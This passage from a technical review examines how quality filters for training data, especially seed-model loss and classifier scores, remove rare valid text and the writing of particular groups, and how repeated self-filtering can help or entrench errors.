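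They dealt with this by setting a minimum for each class, equal to half of what the class would have kept if the filter had cut the same fraction of every class. If a filter kept 60% of the data, for example, a class of 1,000 images would keep at least 300. Results were worse without this rule.

Sorscher and colleagues found that light filtering did little damage to individual classes. They compared a model trained on all of ImageNet with models trained on 80% of it, each using a different score to select the images. Accuracy stayed similar in all 1,000 classes, dropping very slightly in those that were already hardest. They probably kept a minimum number of images per class, so the result may not hold for a filter that doesn't.

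*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) found much greater harm from stricter filters. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images for which the network's confidence in the correct label varied most during training. On CIFAR-100, it was arguably the best method by average accuracy with one of the networks tested. But average accuracy didn't show how unevenly the method cut the classes. When it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes entirely and tended to cut most from those that were already hardest for models to classify.

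EL2N, which is closer to a loss, was among the less harmful scores. Several methods slightly improved accuracy in the worst class, mostly when they kept 80% to 90% of the data.

Vysogorets and colleagues propose deciding how much of each class to keep from the model's error rate on that class:

share of a class kept = overall share kept × error rate on the class / average error rate

If a developer keeps half of the data and the average error rate is 40%, a class with a 60% error rate keeps 75% of its images and a class with a 20% error rate keeps 25%. If the formula gives a class more than 100%, that class keeps all its images and the other classes share the surplus. Within each class, the method removes images at random.

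Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy in the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6%. The method was also more accurate than EL2N, on average and in the worst classes, on another dataset altered so that some classes were up to 20 times as large as others.

Removing examples at random within each class seems important to the method. Vysogorets and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large classes of numbers, one spread twice as widely as the other. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Randomly deleting half of the narrow class moves the boundary so that it misclassifies 9.1% of each. A filter that deletes the most typical examples also removes more of the narrow class than of the wide one, but the boundary barely moves because the examples near it remain.

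CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in each class, so its hardest classes are not rare, and these experiments are only indirect evidence about rare text. They do show that a filter can delete a whole kind of valid data while average accuracy looks good. The remedy also relies on labels, but a web crawl doesn't come with a list of its subpopulations, and a developer can't set a quota for a group they don't know about.

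### Tracking loss during training

A seed model gives each item a single loss. A developer who trains a model on the pool itself can also record how each item's loss changes during training. D'souza and colleagues (2021) and Siddiqui and colleagues (2022) proposed methods of this kind to separate noisy examples from atypical ones.

The idea is that atypical examples usually have something in common with other data. An oddly lit photograph of a heron still shows a heron, so its loss should begin to fall as the model learns from other photographs of herons. If someone has labelled a photograph of a teapot as a heron, those other photographs don't help, and its loss falls only when the model memorises it. The small-loss rule relies on a similar delay in learning mislabelled examples, but it would also discard the oddly lit heron if the model were slow to learn it.

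Tracking how an example's loss changes during training doesn't always separate rare but valid data from errors. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) scores each training image by how closely changes in its loss follow changes in the average loss on a separate validation set. Images with high scores were representative of their class, and training on the top 10% worked better than training on the bottom 10%. But images with low or negative scores were usually atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, the same mixture that a single loss value produces.

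Feldman's argument suggests a limit for any such method. A rare item may have a recognisable loss curve if the pool contains a few similar items, but without them it has to be memorised, like a wrong label. To tell those two apart, a developer needs information from outside the pool, such as a person's judgement or a larger collection that contains similar items. Tracking loss also requires training on the unfiltered pool first, which removes much of the saving that makes a small seed model attractive.

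A developer could test these methods by adding two known groups of pages to a pool: ordinary pages damaged on purpose, and intact pages from specialist sources missing from the seed set. Counting how many of each a filter removes would give real numbers to replace the invented ones in the first table. Training models with and without each group, and testing them on the specialist subjects, would show how much the lost pages would have helped. The damaged pages should include several kinds of error, because a method that detects scrambled words may miss a wrong date.

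### Separate cutoffs for languages and sources

Another remedy is to rank each language separately and cut the same fraction from each, as CCNet's division into thirds allows. CCNet's English model was trained on 534M of Wikipedia text and its Gujarati model on 12M (the paper doesn't specify the units). With about 45 times less text, the Gujarati training data would have contained far fewer of the words and phrases in the pages the model scored. Perplexities were tightly clustered in some languages and widely spread in others, which Wenzek and colleagues attributed to differences in Wikipedia size rather than in web page quality.

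Separate cutoffs keep a language from losing most of its text just because its seed set is small. This matters most for languages with little text, such as Gujarati, for which the whole crawl yielded only 190 megabytes, compared with 88 megabytes in the Gujarati Wikipedia. The same approach works for other sources whose scores aren't comparable. For example, Li, Song and Wang got better forecasting models by ranking examples within each source dataset.

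But the cutoff still can't separate rare text from errors within a language. The beekeeping forum is now ranked only against other English pages, but it and text in a regional dialect are still ranked by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. Smaller groups would help if the developer could identify them, but a cutoff for beekeeping pages alone requires a way to find those pages and enough of them to rank.

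Removing the same fraction from every group also makes sense only if every group contains the same share of junk. If 10% of the pages in one language are bad and 50% in another, removing the worst third from both deletes good pages from the first and leaves bad ones in the second. The ranking may also be less accurate in a language with a small seed set, and moving the cutoff doesn't correct for that. Speakers of each language could determine how serious these problems are by judging random pages from just above and just below the cutoff. If nearly all the pages just below it are readable and informative, the cutoff is too strict for that language.

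### Selecting for variety

Developers can also require the selected data to be varied. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that text with the highest quality scores made worse training data than a sample from a wider range of scores. The top-scoring documents were also more similar in meaning.

He and colleagues used a GPT model, rather than a loss, to rate documents from 0 to 5 on 11 qualities, including grammar, depth and factual accuracy. Many of these ratings were correlated, so they used principal component analysis to combine them into new, uncorrelated scores. They then selected the top text on each of the first four scores, so that one kind of good document couldn't fill the whole dataset.

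The models have 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Their accuracy is averaged over five benchmarks. The table's perplexity filter follows the method of Ankner and colleagues.

| Selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.2% |
| Perplexity filter, top 100 billion tokens | 62.7% |
| Perplexity filter, sample from the top 700 billion | 63.9% |
| Average of the four new scores, top 100 billion | 58.6% |
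| Average of the four new scores, sample from the top 700 billion | 63.7% |
| Top text on each of the four new scores | 66.0% |

Taking only the top of a single ranking did worse than random selection with both kinds of score, though with perplexity the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The largest gain came from using several scores separately, which suggests that a developer might do the same with losses from several seed models, each trained on a different kind of trusted text. A forum post with a high loss under a model trained on Wikipedia might then have a low loss under one trained on conversation.

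A rule that favors unusual documents can select corrupted pages first, because they are often unlike anything else in the pool. A rule that reserves space for every cluster of similar documents will also reserve some for a cluster of spam. He et al. limit this risk by requiring each document to score well on at least one of four measures, but this still removes valid documents that score badly on all four. Their benchmarks test general knowledge and common sense, so they can't show whether the extra variety included the rare subjects that a seed-based filter would remove. Adding known specialist pages and known errors to the pool would show whether a variety rule keeps more of one than of the other.

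## Does the filter pass on the seed set's biases?

When a filter removes valid text along with errors, that valid text may come mainly from particular groups of people. A seed set could cause this by over-representing some writers and subjects. The score would then favour similar text, and the filter would remove other people's text at higher rates. The target model would learn less from those people's writing and so serve them worse.

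Most researchers have measured only scores and removal rates, without training a target model to see who is worse off. They have also mostly studied classifiers, image-caption similarity scores and language rules. One large study includes filtering by a seed model's loss, which gave different results from a classifier using the same seed set.

### Who writes the usual seed sets

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card et al., 2022) reviews the collections that developers most often treat as good text. Wikipedia, for example, has more male than female editors and covers rural areas less thoroughly than cities. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are US presidents.

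OpenWebText, a public recreation of the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, has a similar problem. One percent of its 311,000 web domains supply 75% of its documents, and the largest sources are British and American news organisations such as the BBC and the *Washington Post*.

The usual seed sets are unrepresentative. A different seed set, such as the instructions and simple explanations that Li and colleagues used, would be unrepresentative in a different way.

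### Scoring school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from its published description to find out whose writing a filter tends to keep. They trained their version on a seed set of 240 million tokens, divided equally among Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, and on 240 million tokens of Common Crawl as examples of ordinary web text.

They then scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. The articles are all the same kind of writing, and the researchers could use each school's address to compare scores with census data on the area. The table, based on 968 schools, shows how the average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed with each factor when the others stayed the same.

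| Difference between schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 points |
| 17 points more adults with a university degree | +1 point |
| Home values twice as high | +1 point |
| Four times as many students | +1 point |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county and 60% of local adults have degrees, while another is in an 80% rural county and only 20% do. If the urban school also has four times as many students and nearby homes cost eight times as much, its articles would score about 12 points higher on average.

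Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject could matter much more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so wealthier schools may score higher partly because their students write more about national politics. A filter would still remove more of the poorer schools' articles.

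A developer might accept this if the high-scoring text were better in other ways. Gururangan and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with three kinds of human judgement about quality. They found no statistically significant difference between its scores for news from reliable and unreliable outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The exam question mattered far more. With grades held equal, essays about misleading advertisements scored almost 70 points higher than essays about whether to travel in a group. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and novels, and also lower than amateur fan fiction.

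### The same seed with two kinds of score

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues studied a much wider range of writers in *AboutMe* (2024). They found 10.3 million websites with a page describing the site's creator, and extracted the creator's interests, occupation and location where possible. They then scored another page, chosen at random from each site, with ten filters, four for identifying English text and six for quality.

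One of the quality filters is CCNet's English seed model, the 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues also trained classifiers, one on Wikipedia and others on different seeds. They simulated a strict filter that keeps only the best-scoring 10% of pages and a light one that removes only the worst-scoring 10%. If a filter's scores didn't depend on a site's subject, every percentage in this table would be close to 10%.

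| Score | Seed set | Subject the strict filter kept most | Subject the light filter removed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Classifier | Reddit-linked pages | News and media, 32% | Property sales, 20% |
| Classifier | Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Classifier | Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and repairs, 22% |
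| Perplexity | Wikipedia | Law, 24% | Fashion, 24% |

Changing the classifier's seed set changed whose pages it favoured. With Reddit-linked pages as the seed, the strict filter kept 43% of pages from game developers' sites. With Wikipedia as the seed, the classifier favoured sites by sopranos and orchestral conductors, among others. Even with the light cutoff, all four classifiers removed between 20% and 33% of home inspectors' pages.

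The kind of score also mattered. The Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia seed model ranked subjects quite differently, with a correlation of only 0.38. For example, sites about insurance and dental care were among those the classifier removed most often, but they scored fairly well on perplexity. We therefore can't assume that a seed model and a classifier will rank subjects the same way, even if both were trained on Wikipedia.

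The seed model and the classifier also scored regions differently. After adjusting for subject, page length and other factors, Lucy and colleagues found that the seed model scored Asian sites 0.10 standard deviations below African sites, and European sites 0.06 above African sites. The classifier scored Asian sites slightly above African ones.

One likely reason is that the seed model partly measures how English a page is. Its ranking of subjects had a correlation of 0.86 with that of a common English-detection classifier. Lucy and colleagues found that pages from regions with lower English scores contained more paragraphs in other languages, and that the detectors also misclassified some English text as another language, especially text with product names and foreign place names. An English 5-gram model would probably give the same material a high loss, so the filter may remove a bilingual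 Korean business site even though its English is good.

The seed model also favoured people in better-paid and more prestigious occupations, with correlations of 0.21 for pay and 0.22 for prestige. The classifiers all favoured prestigious occupations too, but none of their scores correlated significantly with pay. The strict perplexity filter kept 12% of individuals' pages and 9% of organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted that filters would prefer the more polished writing of organisations.

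Some of these removals may be justified, because many of the fashion and shopping pages were lists of product names or specifications, which would teach a language model little. Subject, region, length and the other factors together explained only 8% of the variation in the seed model's scores.

### Dialect and second-language English

Several studies have measured how well language models predict text by different groups. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher models, reports higher perplexity on tweets in language typical of African American users than on tweets in language typical of white users. Larger models predicted both kinds better, but the gap did not close.

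Other researchers found the same pattern in different material. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) reports that models generally had more difficulty filling in missing words in African American English than in matching mainstream text, especially missing verb phrases. African American English has its own consistent grammar, in which "he be driving", for example, describes a habit. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports higher perplexity on reasoning questions in the dialect than on standard English versions. *Classist Tools* (2024) reports a similar pattern for social class, with Llama 2 and Mistral assigning lower perplexity to the speech of higher-class speakers in British and American shows.

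All these models had trained on broad collections of text, so their losses are only indirect evidence about a seed model. A model trained only on Wikipedia has even less dialect in its training data, so its gap may well be larger. Subtracting a general model's loss wouldn't remove the part of the gap that comes from the seed set.

The size of the penalty may also depend on whether the model can adapt to a text's dialect as it processes the text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) proposes testing this by giving a model an opening in one of two varieties of English and measuring its perplexity on continuations in both. A model that adapts should have lower perplexity on a dialect continuation when the opening is also in dialect. It might therefore give a long page in dialect a high loss only near the start. A 5-gram model can't adapt like this because it uses only the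 previous four tokens.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 actual filters for quality, language or toxicity, including some n-gram perplexity filters. They scored equal numbers of web pages that an automatic classifier had labelled as African American English and as white mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American English pages. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their seed sets.

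The labels make this result hard to interpret. Native speakers checked pages from C4 that the same classifier had rated at least 90% likely to be African American English, and found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. If the pages in the filtering test were similar, the filters may often have been penalising keyword lists. The pages labelled African American English were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters are more likely to keep long pages.

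Text by second-language writers may instead have lower perplexity. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) compared the abstracts of 1,574 accepted papers from a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after adjusting for the papers' review ratings. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the vocabulary in second-language writers' exam essays sound more native, the essays' perplexity rose.

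A filter that keeps low-loss text could therefore favour such writing, and one that keeps high-loss text could remove more of it. Liang and colleagues studied detectors of AI-written text, most of them built on GPT-2, so a Wikipedia seed model might not rank the abstracts the same way. Their results are still a reason to measure each group separately, because a filter may penalise one kind of unfamiliar English and reward another.

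### People and places in image data

In vision, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024) examined the CLIP similarity filter that many developers use on captioned images from the web. They scored 12.8 million image-caption pairs with OpenAI's CLIP model and kept the top 30%.

CLIP learned from English captions, and the filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions, a higher share than for any other common language. Western European languages such as Spanish and Dutch came next. The filter generally removed more of the images from websites with non-Western country domains than from those with Western ones. This gap was smaller among English captions alone, so language explains part of it. The filter also removed captions with words such as "gay" and "transgender" more often than captions with other identity words.

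Hong and colleagues used face-recognition software to estimate the gender and age of people in 11,000 images that each showed one face. There were 42% more images of men than of women before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. The filter removed images of older women especially often, but it kept images of girls and young women more often than those of boys and young men.

The researchers call this exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes more of a group that is already scarce. This amplification did not happen for every group. When they sorted faces by similarity to photographs of people who had reported their own race, images in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least often. Images in the white group, which made up two-thirds of the total, passed less often than those in the Black and Latino groups.

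These results show that removal rates differ, but not how much of the difference comes from CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not released. Websites also differ in how carefully they describe their images. If sites in one country write more accurate captions, a filter using an unbiased similarity score would still keep more of their images. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not train a target model to measure the effect of the removals.

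### Does the finished model serve people worse?

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did train target models in *No Filter*, though their filter was a simple rule that kept only pairs with English captions. They compared three versions of a large web dataset: English captions only, captions in all languages, and all captions translated into English. They trained three models per version, each on 10 billion examples, to measure the variation between runs.

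| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items from 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Everyday objects from six regions | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Matching images to captions (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

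The English-only models were worst on all four international tests and best on ImageNet and COCO, whose images come mostly from Western countries. A developer who chose a filter by its ImageNet score would choose the one that does worst on the international tests. But much of the gain on those tests came from translation. Including the other languages without translating them raised accuracy on household items by only 0.3 points.

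The household photographs also come with each family's income. With English-only training, accuracy was 29.9% for the poorest group and 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on all the translated data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. The filter therefore widened the gap by 5.1 points, but most of the gap remained without it.

The difference was larger when Pouget and colleagues tested what the models had learned about places. They gave each model 25 example photographs per country and measured how well it identified the country in new ones. On photographs of everyday objects, accuracy was 23% after training on English-only data and 37% after training on data in all languages.

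This is good evidence that a filter can make a model worse for particular groups. Filtering by a seed model's loss might do less damage, though, because a language rule removes nearly all of a group's captions, while a loss filter may remove only a somewhat larger share than average.

For text, there is evidence that finished models serve some groups worse than others, but little of it connects the disparity to a filter. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that models were consistently more accurate on questions in standard American English than on the same kinds of question in African American English. The models' training data would probably have contained little African American English even without filtering, so this comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

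High loss is also an imperfect predictor of how badly a model will serve someone. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, researchers altered words and characters in standard English questions until the models' perplexity rose. Accuracy fell, but for large models it fell less than on real dialect questions.

### Can a broader seed fix it?

Gururangan and colleagues argue that every way of building a text collection favours some kinds of language, so no filter is neutral, and that the right choice depends on what the model is for. Leaving the web unfiltered is also a choice about which language to favour. In RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered crawl, Deas and colleagues' classifier labelled only 0.18% of documents as African American English.

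A more practical reply is to broaden the seed set. Gururangan and colleagues recommend collecting text from under-represented people and including more genres. In theory, a small addition could make a large difference to a seed model. If a kind of text makes up 1% of the seed set, a model that learns the mixture perfectly will have a total loss on a document of that kind at most log(100), or 4.6 nats, higher on average than a model trained on that kind alone. In a thousand-token document, that is less than 0.005 nats per token.

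Real seed models won't come close to this limit if the added text is too small a sample to learn from. A 5-gram model must be trained on many of a dialect's word sequences, and 1% of a small seed set may not contain enough of them. The developer could instead train a separate seed model on each variety of text and rank documents within each variety.

A classifier's score also depends on how common a dialect is in the pool, because it reflects the ratio of the dialect's share of the seed set to its share of the pool. If a dialect makes up 1% of the seed set and 0.2% of the pool, the ratio is 5 and the classifier will favour it. At 0.1% of the seed set, the ratio is 0.5 and the classifier will penalise it. A developer who wants equal treatment has to estimate how common the dialect is in the pool, which is difficult if automatic labels are as unreliable as those Deas and colleagues tested.

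The added text also has to be genuine. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to judge C4 pages with features of African American English. The speakers rated 51% of the pages as unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these were machine-generated, and others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. Using such pages as a seed would train the filter to prefer imitations. Conversations recorded with speakers' consent would be a better source, although they are less like the written pages that the filter scores.

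A broader filter can still control quality. Pouget and colleagues used a similarity filter trained on worldwide data to remove about 60% of the pairs, then repeated their comparison. Translated data from all languages still did better than English-only data on the international tests they report for this comparison. CCNet is an older example for text. It scores each language with a separate model trained on that language's Wikipedia, although these models still give better scores to encyclopedic writing.

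The order of training can also help. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated worldwide data for the first five-sixths of its training and on English-only data for the rest. It scored 45.9% on landmarks and 70.3% on ImageNet, compared with 43.8% and 70.4% for a model trained on English-only data throughout. With the order reversed, the model scored 46.2% on landmarks but only 68.5% on ImageNet. Developers may therefore be able to use a narrow filter late in training and still keep some of what the model learned from broader data.

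### When removal does little harm

A filter can remove a group's data at a higher rate without producing worse results for that group. Pouget and colleagues found that English-only filtering made little difference to accuracy on the concepts chosen by Tamil and Swahili speakers. It also made no significant difference to how well models matched images from 36 language regions to English captions. The researchers suspect that this second test favored the filter, because tourists probably took many of the photographs from non-Western countries.

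Some removed text may also have misrepresented the group it appeared to come from. Native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study judged about a quarter of the African American English in C4 to reinforce stereotypes, and 29% to be inappropriate for a language model to produce. But they agreed very little with one another on these questions, so the figures are rough. Lucy and colleagues add that some writers would prefer that companies not train on their work at all.

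### An audit that would settle it

Researchers could test the whole argument by changing only the seed set. They would train several seed models of the same size, for example one on Wikipedia alone, one on Wikipedia with recorded conversation, and one on a mixture balanced across regions and dialects. Each seed model would select the same number of tokens from the same pool, and the researchers would train identical target models on the results. They would also train a target model on a random selection of the same size, to measure the gaps between groups without any quality filter.

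The researchers would report how much of each group's text the filter removed and how well the target model served that group. They should have native speakers check the group labels, and should compare removal rates on pages of similar length and subject. They could test the models by asking the same questions in several dialects and including questions about places and occupations that the usual seed sets cover poorly. Several training runs per seed set would show which differences are larger than chance.

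Repeating the audit with a classifier and a loss-difference score would show whether the choice of score affects the trained model as much as it affected which pages were removed in *AboutMe*. If a broader seed set reduces both the removal of a group's text and the model's errors for that group, the original seed set was at least partly responsible for them. If removal rates change but errors don't, developers would do better to collect more text from that group than to adjust the filter.

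## What happens when a model trained on filtered data filters again

A developer can use a model trained on filtered data as the reference model for another round of filtering, so the first round affects what the second one keeps. If the first filter mostly removed junk, the new model may detect junk better. But if the first filter removed too much of some valid kind of text, the new model has trained on less of it and may rank it even lower.

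### Cutoffs and deletions in a loop

If a developer keeps the best half of the remaining data in each round, about 3% of the pool is left after five rounds. This happens even if the whole pool was clean, because a percentage cutoff removes the same share regardless of quality. With a fixed score threshold, such as a loss of 3 nats per token, filtering can stop once every remaining item passes.

Repeated filtering with a loss threshold may stop removing examples while bad ones remain. Each new model trains on the examples that passed the last filter, which lowers its loss on them whether they are good or bad. One way to avoid this is to split those examples in two and score each half with a model trained on the other.

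The developer also has to decide whether deletions are permanent. If each round filters only the pages the previous round kept, a page removed by mistake never returns. If each new model instead scores the whole original pool, the page can come back, and keeping the best 30% leaves 30% of that pool after any number of rounds.

### Young's proposal

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026), a position paper without experiments, proposes removing harmful text from training data in repeated rounds, with every deletion permanent. A model trained on the whole corpus scores each document against a written set of rules, and the developer deletes the documents that score above a fixed threshold. A new model then trains on what remains and filters it again. The score is a judgement about content, not a loss, and the method needs no seed set.

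Young expects the first model to catch obvious material, such as slurs and direct instructions for violence, and later models to catch subtler cases because they have trained on cleaner text. A second round could be worthwhile even if it is less effective than the first. If the first round removes 80% and the second removes half of the rest, 10% of the harmful text remains instead of 20%.

A model may need to have trained on harmful text to recognise it, in which case the filter could get worse with each round. Young thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because overtly harmful text would look anomalous to a model trained on Wikipedia, textbooks and scientific papers. But looking anomalous is much the same as having a high loss under the seed model, and valid text of unfamiliar kinds also has a high loss.

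### Checking Young's results

Young proves that the loop converges. Filtering only removes documents and the corpus is finite, so eventually the model trained on the corpus flags nothing in it for removal. The proof is correct, but an empty corpus also meets this condition, and so would a corpus of harmful text if the model trained on it didn't flag that text. Young acknowledges that the result guarantees self-consistency but not agreement with human values.

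Young also argues that harmful text declines exponentially. If each round removes a fraction p of the harmful documents that remain, the share left after n rounds is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each round removes 80% of the harmful documents (p = 80%), 1,000 fall to 200 after one round, 40 after two and 8 after three. This decline requires the filter's quality to stay constant, which is the only condition Young gives, but it also requires each round to catch documents that the last one missed. If 200 documents escaped because they were politely worded, and every later model misses them for the same reason, all 200 will remain after ten rounds.

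Mistakes can compound in the same way. If each round wrongly deletes 5% of the remaining harmless documents, only 77% of the original ones are left after five rounds.

The last result limits how much useful text the filter removes:

K ≥ 1 − S × |B| / |U|

Here S is the share of harmful documents removed and K is the share of useful documents kept. |U| is the number of useful documents, and |B| is the number of those that are also harmful, such as some chemistry texts. Young states that the formula holds for any corpus, but it fails when every document is deleted. S is then 1 and K is 0, whereas under the formula K would be at least 1 − |B|/|U|.

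The bound needs two further assumptions. The filter must never delete a useful document that is harmless, and it must not delete dual-use documents at a higher rate than other harmful ones. Suppose there are 900 useful documents and 100 harmful ones, with 50 dual-use documents counted in both groups. If the filter deletes 50 harmful documents, the formula gives a minimum of 97.2% of useful documents surviving. If all 50 deleted documents are dual-use, only 94.4% survive. Repeated filtering makes a disproportionate loss of dual-use documents more likely, since Young expects early rounds to remove the plainly harmful text and leave the dual-use cases for later.

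Young suggests a gentler version that changes how often the model trains on each document instead of deleting any. In each round, the developer multiplies a document's weight by the share of comparisons it wins against other documents. The weights can still diverge quickly. If two documents start with equal weight and one keeps winning 60% of its comparisons while the other keeps winning 40%, the first has about 58 times as much weight as the second after ten rounds.

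### Experiments with more than one round

Nait Saada and colleagues filtered in two rounds by classifier score. They first kept the top 20% of a web corpus, using a classifier with OpenOrca as its seed set. They then used this selection as the seed set for a second classifier and kept the top 1% of its ranking. A model trained on the first selection reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the second reached 53.8%.

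The second selection was also much stricter, and in most of the other experiments a stricter cutoff raised accuracy without a second classifier. A fairer test would compare the second selection with the top 1% of the first classifier's ranking.

It is also unclear what the second classifier can add. When the seed set is the top 20% of the pool, every document in it is five times as common there as in the pool. An ideal classifier ranks documents by that ratio, so it would give them all the same score. The real one was imperfect and may simply have favoured more extreme examples of what the first had selected.

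In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) ran four rounds of self-filtering on 11.5 million image-caption pairs from the web. They trained a CLIP model on all the pairs, used it to select the 30% whose images and captions matched best, and trained a new model from scratch on that selection. Each new model then rated the whole pool again. The models' scores are averages over 38 tasks.

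| Model | How the researchers chose its data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | No filter | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| Round 2 | Best 30% according to round 1 | 14.6 ± 0.4 |
| Round 3 | Best 30% according to round 2 | 15.4 ± 0.3 |
| Round 4 | Best 30% according to round 3 | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
| Comparison | Best 30% according to OpenAI's CLIP | 15.8 ± 0.2 |
| Four times as much training | No filter | 18.4 ± 0.9 |

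Repeated filtering brought the selection close to the one made by OpenAI's much stronger model, without any trusted data. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds of filtering, and the last gain was within the variation between runs. Training one model on unfiltered data for as long as all four rounds combined gave a much better result, so the loop wasted compute unless the developer had another use for the final selection.

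### When refitting on low-loss data works

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) analyses a loop that usually starts with a model trained on all the data rather than on a trusted seed. Each round selects the fixed fraction of examples with the lowest loss, trains on them, and scores every example again. The aim is to find the model and the subset of that size that together give the lowest total loss.

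When each round selects the lowest-loss examples and then fully refits the model to them, neither step can raise the total loss on the selected examples. That total therefore converges, but possibly at a poor solution.

For linear models, Shen and Sanghavi proved that the loop approaches the right answer if

- the errors are only in the outputs, such as wrong labels, and not in the inputs
- the share of correct examples is above some minimum
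- the developer keeps a smaller share than that of the correct examples
- there are enough examples for the number of weights, and the inputs are varied enough.

Each round then at least halves the distance between the model's weights and the true ones, apart from an error that comes from random noise in the outputs and remains even with unlimited data. Web text does not meet the condition about inputs, because a language model predicts each token and then uses it as context for the next.

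The loop can fail when the starting model is systematically wrong. Shen and Sanghavi also studied data that mixes several consistent patterns. On such data, the loop moves towards whichever pattern the starting model is close enough to, provided that the pattern covers more of the data than the developer keeps.

For example, suppose 55% of points lie on the line y = x and 45% on y = −x, and each round keeps the 40% of points with the lowest loss. A model that starts with a slope of 0.5 moves towards 1, and one that starts at −0.5 moves towards −1, the minority pattern. The losses don't show which line is correct. By analogy, a seed set could help by giving the loop a good start, but a badly chosen one could lead it to the wrong pattern.

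They also tested the method on a small sample of MNIST digits in which every mislabelled example of a given digit had the same wrong label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Share of labels that are correct | Train on everything | One round | Five rounds | Train on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7 | 74.3 | 85.0 | 92.4 |
| 70% | 80.7 | 84.1 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| 80% | 89.9 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 92.9 |
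| 90% | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 93.2 |

Repeating the filtering helped a lot when 40% of the labels were wrong but hardly at all when 10% were. Even in the worst case, most labels were correct. If most images of a digit had the same wrong label, the model would probably learn that label first and the loop would discard the correct ones.

Another experiment shows the value of scoring all the data again. Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on a mixture of 80% digits and 20% pictures of clothing, selecting images by the loss of the part of the model that learns to recognise real images. After one round, the share of digits in the selection had fallen slightly, to 76.8%. It then rose to 92.0%, 96.1%, 99.7% and finally 100%. If rejected images had been deleted permanently, the digits lost in the first round could not have returned.

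### How a loop can entrench its mistakes

The clearest evidence of entrenchment comes from models that train on their own labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) gave a network 500 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and had it label the rest. The simplest version of this method got 52.4% of validation images wrong, while a network trained on the 500 labelled images alone got 43.6% wrong, though on a separate set of test images. The self-trained network had fitted its own wrong labels and become more certain of them, a problem known as confirmation bias.

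Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a bias stays bounded. In their setting, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model to a growing dataset. Suppose that training adds at most δ to whatever bias is already in the data, and that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does. The model's bias then never differs from that of the original human data by more than

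δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is 5δ if the model labels 80% of the new examples and 2δ if it labels 50%. The limit holds for any number of rounds, but only if humans keep supplying labels.

They tested this on images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. The results were much worse on a task with photographs of people's activities. In the activities they examined, 70% of the people in the data were labelled as women, but the first model predicted women 90% of the time. δ was therefore already 20 points, which made the limit too loose to be useful. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 95% to 97% of the time.

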